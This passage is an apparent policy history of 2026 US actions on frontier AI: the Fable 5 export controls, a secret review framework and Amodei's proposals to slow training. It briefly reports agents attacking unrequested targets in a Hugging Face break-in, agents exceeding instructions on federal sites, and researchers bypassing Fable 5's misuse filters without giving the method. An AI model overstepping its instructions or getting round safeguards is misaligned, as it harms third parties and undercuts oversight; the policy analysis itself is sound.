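| Software flaws | Set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to find flaws and coordinate repairs | Nothing; they may take part |
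| Tests of hacking ability | Create a classified test within 60 days and decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | Nothing; they may ask whether a model qualifies |
| Early access | Design a framework for it within 60 days | Nothing; they may offer access for up to 30 days |

The 30-day window ends when a company gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may be long before the public gets it. If Anthropic had followed this schedule with Mythos Preview, the government would have received the model on 8 March and the Glasswing partners would have received it on 7 April. The public would not have got Fable 5 until 9 June, 93 days after the government received Mythos Preview. Most of that wait would have been Anthropic's choice, but cutting the window to 30 days doesn't guarantee the public a short delay.

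Sacks and an ally at the National Economic Council also pushed for a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Tech Policy Press reads this as explicitly forbidding an FDA for AI. Read literally, the clause only prevents officials from using that section as their authority to require one. Another clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

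Companies that stayed out might also be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners, lawyers at the firm Skadden warned (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed out that a classified threshold would let officials cover more models without telling the public.

### The dispute over Fable 5

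Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the signing, with filters meant to keep users from the underlying model's hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the filters and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Bessent. He did so the same day, but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

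The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. The American government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

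Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious flaw, Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. He said the flaw made a "cyber weapon" operable. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials add that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. The officials also say they had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the June order. If so, it was an odd test, because the agencies still had more than seven weeks to design the framework.

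Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and says it had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company said that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It also warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all frontier releases, since no company can yet make a model that resists every bypass.

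The factual dispute is about how much the bypass helped an attacker beyond what other public models already offered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of review, reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and the eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could all do the same. Anthropic had much to gain from this result, but it named the models, and both Amazon and the government had the original report and could have contradicted Anthropic.

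The way the dispute ended also fits Anthropic's account better. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government then lifted the controls. Blocking one technique would have been a poor remedy if Fable 5's safeguards had failed broadly. But officials may just have wanted a settlement. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

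A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards also can't explain why the government restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected partners. Herrera and Nolan offer a better explanation, drawing on Washington Post reporting. The administration had approved 111 further organisations to get Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was nevertheless pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Amazon report may therefore have affected when the government imposed the controls more than whether it did so.

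The legal basis was uncertain as well. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter. Rozenshtein found it plausible that these rules cover access to a model's weights, but less plausible that they cover sending questions to a model on Anthropic's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote use, which suggests its members doubted the existing law was enough. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The controls ended after 18 days, before a court could settle the question.

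Anthropic had helped make the case against itself by saying publicly for two months that models of this class were too dangerous to release freely. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually agree. Other companies could conclude that it is safer to describe their models less frankly.

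They would have had some grounds for this in May, when the government was paying much less attention to OpenAI's growing list of vetted GPT-5.5 users. By late June the difference had narrowed. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI did not consider this process quite optimal.

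### What other governments could get

Foreign governments and companies had wanted Mythos since April so they could check their own software. Many of the 111 organisations on the approved list were abroad. The controls then removed their access, and that of every ordinary user of Fable 5, in one evening. Some European lawmakers called the power to do this a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

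European law did little to help governments get access to restricted models. The AI Act sets binding duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, but it doesn't require any company to offer one, and the EU can't overrule an American export control. A government that wanted a restricted model needed the developer's agreement and, after 12 June, the US government's as well.

G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France that week. On 17 June Trump and Amodei joined a discussion with more than two dozen political and business leaders, where Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Lutnick, who had signed the controls five days earlier, led meetings at the summit on expanding access to advanced models. His two roles can fit together, because the United States can offer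 allies access as a favour once that access needs American approval.

On 26 June the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic was still discussing with officials when its international partners could regain access. Allied governments that test models themselves, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, therefore had to consider that the US government might decide which models they could access and when.

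### Whether Mythos reversed American policy

Goldman's May article *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, calling the change of course "a 180". Some officials' words and actions support this description more than others' do.

| Official | Before Mythos | After Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, vice president | February 2025: "hand-wringing about safety" won't win the AI future | September 2026: prefers working with AI companies to regulating them |
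| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | June 2025: innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" | June 2026: signs the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| David Sacks, adviser | October 2025: accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering to capture regulation | May 2026: helps to stop the first order; June 2026: defends the controls |

Lutnick's position changed the most. In his 2025 remark, he announced a new name for the government's AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". Judging by his September remarks in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vance's position barely changed. Sacks continued to oppose general licensing while supporting action against one company.

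Some of what looked new in May had already been going on quietly. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier agreements with developers dated from August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Even the March framework called for agencies to have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and the security concerns they raise. Levi and colleagues see the June order as continuing the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023.

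The June order is easier to trace to Mythos. Hassett named the model when he explained the planned order on 6 May, saying that "Mythos is the first" and that officials had to build a system for the models that followed. Officials have rarely linked an AI policy to a specific model so directly at the time. The order's contents also suggest a link, since it deals almost entirely with hacking and Davis Wright Tremaine thought its clearinghouse for software flaws resembled Project Glasswing. The order came 56 days after the Mythos announcement, whereas Biden's came 334 days after ChatGPT's launch, though Biden's was much broader and imposed a reporting requirement on companies.

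It is unclear whether officials were responding to Mythos Preview's ability or to Anthropic's decision to restrict it. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 nearly matched it in one hacking test but received less attention from officials, which suggests that ability alone didn't determine their reaction. But the restriction can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.5 also came second, was weaker at writing exploits, and came from a company on better terms with the White House. If Anthropic had said nothing, GPT-5.5 might have raised the same questions a few weeks later, with less drama and perhaps without a meeting of bankers.

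Other causes may have contributed. Sacks left his post less than two weeks before the announcement, too short a gap to separate the effects of the two events by date. His departure probably made the order easier to propose, but in May he still had enough influence to stop it and then to shorten the window. His departure also doesn't explain why the order was about hacking.

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic gives a motive for singling out the company in June. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly celebrated the June controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. But the quarrel is a poor explanation for the framework,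 which also covers Anthropic's rivals, or for the request to delay GPT-5.6.

Financial officials' fears stemmed mostly from Mythos, so they were one way the model affected policy. Bessent was concerned about what it could do to banks. Axios reported that Wiles was receptive to his concerns and helped to reopen communication with Anthropic. The order also shows Bessent's influence, since it gives the clearinghouse to the Treasury even though CISA specialises in software security. Real attacks added to the concern. Davis Wright Tremaine cites a report by the security firm CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries using AI had risen 89% in a year.

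Public opinion probably gave officials more room to act but did not decide what they did. On 22 May the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI's dangers, published a poll of Republican voters. In the poll, 79% wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threatened national security. The institute had an interest in the result, and there is no earlier poll with the same questions to show whether Mythos changed voters' views. The day before the poll was published, Trump had abandoned a much weaker measure after a few phone calls. Voters also worried about jobs, children and data centres, none of which the order addresses.

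The Forecasting Research Institute's survey from that spring doesn't isolate the effect of a single release either, because it measured the rise in expectations over nine months that included many other releases.

The restricted release drew officials' attention within days and soon gave American agencies access to the model. It also made them more willing to intervene, but the June order gave them no power over releases that they didn't already have in March. The export controls were based on older law, and the early-access scheme was voluntary for companies.

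### The framework after June

Anthropic consented under some pressure. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, and that he could reimpose the controls if it did not. Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to set aside a large amount of computing power for government tests. It asked for the rules to become law and apply equally to all frontier developers. Days before the controls, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

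The administration finished the framework in August, around the 60-day deadline, but didn't publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies invited to the White House had agreed to it. The public didn't know which models it covered, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. The order had called for a classified test of hacking ability, since attackers could exploit the details, but it hadn't called for keeping the whole framework secret.

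Secrecy also favours large companies, because small developers can't plan releases around rules they haven't seen. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, according to Fortune's source, and open-source developers were largely left out. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework's text.

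The framework also makes release dates harder to interpret. When a company delayed a model in 2023, outsiders could at least assume the decision was its own. Since August 2026, they often can't tell whether a company is still testing, has chosen to wait, or is giving the government its 30 days.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord promising "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord was more a response to that summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, than to anything Anthropic had withheld in April. It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

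Two weeks later the framework was still secret, and it was unclear whether companies could share covered models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a de facto licensing system. The label is partly right, because OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 on request and every developer had seen what happened to Fable 5. But no company formally needs a licence, and a real licensing system would tell applicants what they have to prove and let them appeal.

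In the week of the June order, members of Congress from both parties released a discussion draft that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws, according to Pillsbury. Democrats made large gains in the November midterm elections. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight and advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. It also advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. California and New York already had binding laws on frontier models before Mythos.

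## Proposals in late 2026 to slow the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose models had led the White House to test frontier AI, asked the whole industry to slow down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed within hours. By the end of November Anthropic had postponed training its next generation of models, and OpenAI had halted training twice.

OpenAI's staging of GPT-2 and Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview both applied to finished models, so they changed only what outsiders could see. Most of the autumn's proposals would instead slow the development of new models, by slowing training or a company's use of models in its own research. New models kept coming out in the meantime, so anyone who judged the slowdown by new products would have seen little sign of it.

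### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the frontier. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. This alarmed him, and he feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

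He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because developers couldn't have used the time well. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought that an extra year or two with models like those of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

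The September plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, to let them check its promises and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law, so Amodei wanted an American antitrust waiver, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

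Altman promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. He said the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to accept outside tests and embedded evaluators. The government could block a dangerous model's training or internal use as well as its release. A "speed limit" would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.

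Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the weights and improve alignment. He said no incident had caused the delay. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on improving future models. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

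### What each measure slows

That headline could easily mislead readers, because Anthropic plans to start training the model in January, not to release it then. The table separates the two effects.

| Measure | Effect on what outsiders see | Effect on what exists |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | New models arrive later | None directly |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | None until the next generation is due | The next generation arrives later |
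| Anthropic's 14-day wait before research use | None directly | Later models improve slightly more slowly |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, or a lag of nine months | None directly | Later models improve more slowly |
| OpenAI's training halts | Little at first | Models in training arrive later |
| Embedded evaluators | A few outsiders learn about internal models | None directly |

Altman's 30 November proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people would also restrict which AI systems exist. He wanted the limits to rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). He did not say in that statement how to measure superintelligence against people.

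Anthropic's rule delays only the use of a new model for research on improving future models, not its release. The company could sell the model on the day it finishes testing it, even if its own researchers were still waiting to use it. A long wait might bring some releases forward. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux had called an unreleased model the company's biggest competitive advantage, and a company that can't use its best model for research has less reason to keep it secret. But a release would make the wait harder to enforce, since engineers at other companies could use the model in their own research.

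### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI might develop, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That assumes the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Each day of waiting therefore delays the first milestone by up to a day and the second by almost two days.

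The six-week training delay gains far less time. The group's model estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the training run will start late but with better techniques. On these figures, faster progress later cancels about 95% of the delay, which is the rebound that overhang arguments predict.

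Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay may erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival but barely change when someone first builds a dangerous system.

The AI Futures Project wanted a longer wait than 90 days. If the best model improves by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a company that waits 90 days does its research with a model about 3.5 points behind its best. With a nine-month lag, the difference would be

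$$14\times\frac{9}{12}=10.5\text{ points},$$

more than GPT-5's advantage over o1. A lag that long would change how companies do research. It would also be more tempting to evade, and officials would have to inspect work inside the companies to enforce it.

These are forecasts about systems that don't exist, with wide ranges around the medians. The comparison between measures is more useful than the dates. It suggests that repeated short limits on internal use slow AI more than a single longer delay in training.

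### Training halts and continuing releases

OpenAI halted training in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, and again in late September. Hours before the second halt, it disclosed that agents searching federal government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards and that it expected to pause again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI halted training in response to incidents, whereas Anthropic described its own delay as a precaution.

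Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, 58 days after Amodei's first essay. By 18 November OpenAI had listed GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These releases don't prove that the calls for a slowdown were insincere, because companies finish pretraining well before a release and can keep launching products for months without starting a new training run.

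For the same reason, outsiders can't easily tell a real training delay from an ordinary gap between runs. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a sham. Routine scheduling doesn't explain the transfer of senior researchers as easily, and embedded evaluators could settle the question if they are free to report what they find.

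### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf granted that Amodei was probably sincere but objected to letting companies police themselves. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that they would have a conflict of interest if Anthropic's investors paid them, and that if they earned a fifth of what the staff beside them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

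Amodei's November essay partly addresses Karpf's criticism by proposing that the law require evaluators and let the government block models, but it doesn't solve the problem of how evaluators are paid. Karpf also complained that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Anthropic went public less than two weeks before this essay appeared. The training delay is better evidence of sincerity than the proposed rules, because it disadvantages only Anthropic.

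In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread through a "race to the top", but he admits that a company at the front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still too low to justify that speedup.

Critics in China have called the campaign a Cold War tactic. Amodei gave them some grounds for this. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls, and he wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a request that China slow down while it is already behind. The accusation fits Anthropic's own training delay less well, because the delay gives Chinese developers time to catch up. President Trump said in September that the United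 States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China.

Lifland thinks the plan relies too little on China's cooperation. His group thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. It also prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research to Amodei's approach of blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching safety improvements. But the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies could slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal.

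The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, has argued for rules that reach beyond public releases. The federal framework, with its 30 days of early access, applies only once a company plans to share a model. A company can therefore avoid scrutiny by keeping a model internal, even though the model can still speed up research or escape its restrictions. Amodei's proposed risk assessments would close part of this gap because they start with training and internal use.

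### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Companies can also make progress visible without releasing anything. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements of its models going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They show how well each model predicted text at the end of pretraining. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next:

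$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, given the preceding tokens. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news. If these scores use natural logarithms and are averaged per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

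METR fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The earlier pace is an odd baseline, though, because the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. OpenAI must therefore have made little progress on this measure for some time after GPT-4. One possible explanation, from a post in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in a model from about March 2026. If so, much of the jump came from delayed work, and the new pace may not last. The author didn't claim to know this was true but thought METR should have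 considered it.

The chart also plots loss against release dates. If OpenAI held models back for less time in 2026 than before, loss would appear to fall faster than it really did. Publishing the date each model finished pretraining would remove this problem.

Which explanation is right matters for planning, because OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at the new pace and roughly three years at the old one.

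Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful answers. Broader capability indexes don't show the break that METR found in the loss data. METR has suggested that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, but this is only a hypothesis (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

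Pachocki wanted companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and to stay above each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This would slow the development of models themselves, not only their release. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and welcomed shared measures. But a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was also unsure about the metric but preferred it to computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently.

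### Disclosure compared with release

A loss curve can give officials some indication of what is coming without a model being released. OpenAI's chart included an internal model, so outsiders got some indication of the gap between the company's internal and public models. Unlike a released model, a chart can't be used to break into a network or be distilled by rivals. It does show rivals where OpenAI stands, a drawback that Pachocki acknowledged and accepted.

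A released model is much easier to check than a company's internal measurements. Anyone could test DeepSeek R1 or check how good GPT-5 was at mathematics, but outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's measurements on its private code. They have to trust the company, just as they had to trust DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training V3. Embedded evaluators could verify the measurements without the company releasing the model.

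Few legislators will know how to interpret a fall in log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.76. The muted response to o3 in December 2024 suggests that test scores alone don't alarm many people, and log-perplexity is more obscure than most tests. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a more effective disclosure, because mathematicians could check it and newspapers could explain why it mattered. But it showed what one internal model could do, not how fast such models were improving. A testing agency with its own specialists would learn more from regular, verified loss figures, while a legislator would probably learn more from watching the model work. By early December, OpenAI's figures had been public for only two weeks, so it was too soon to trace any policy to them.
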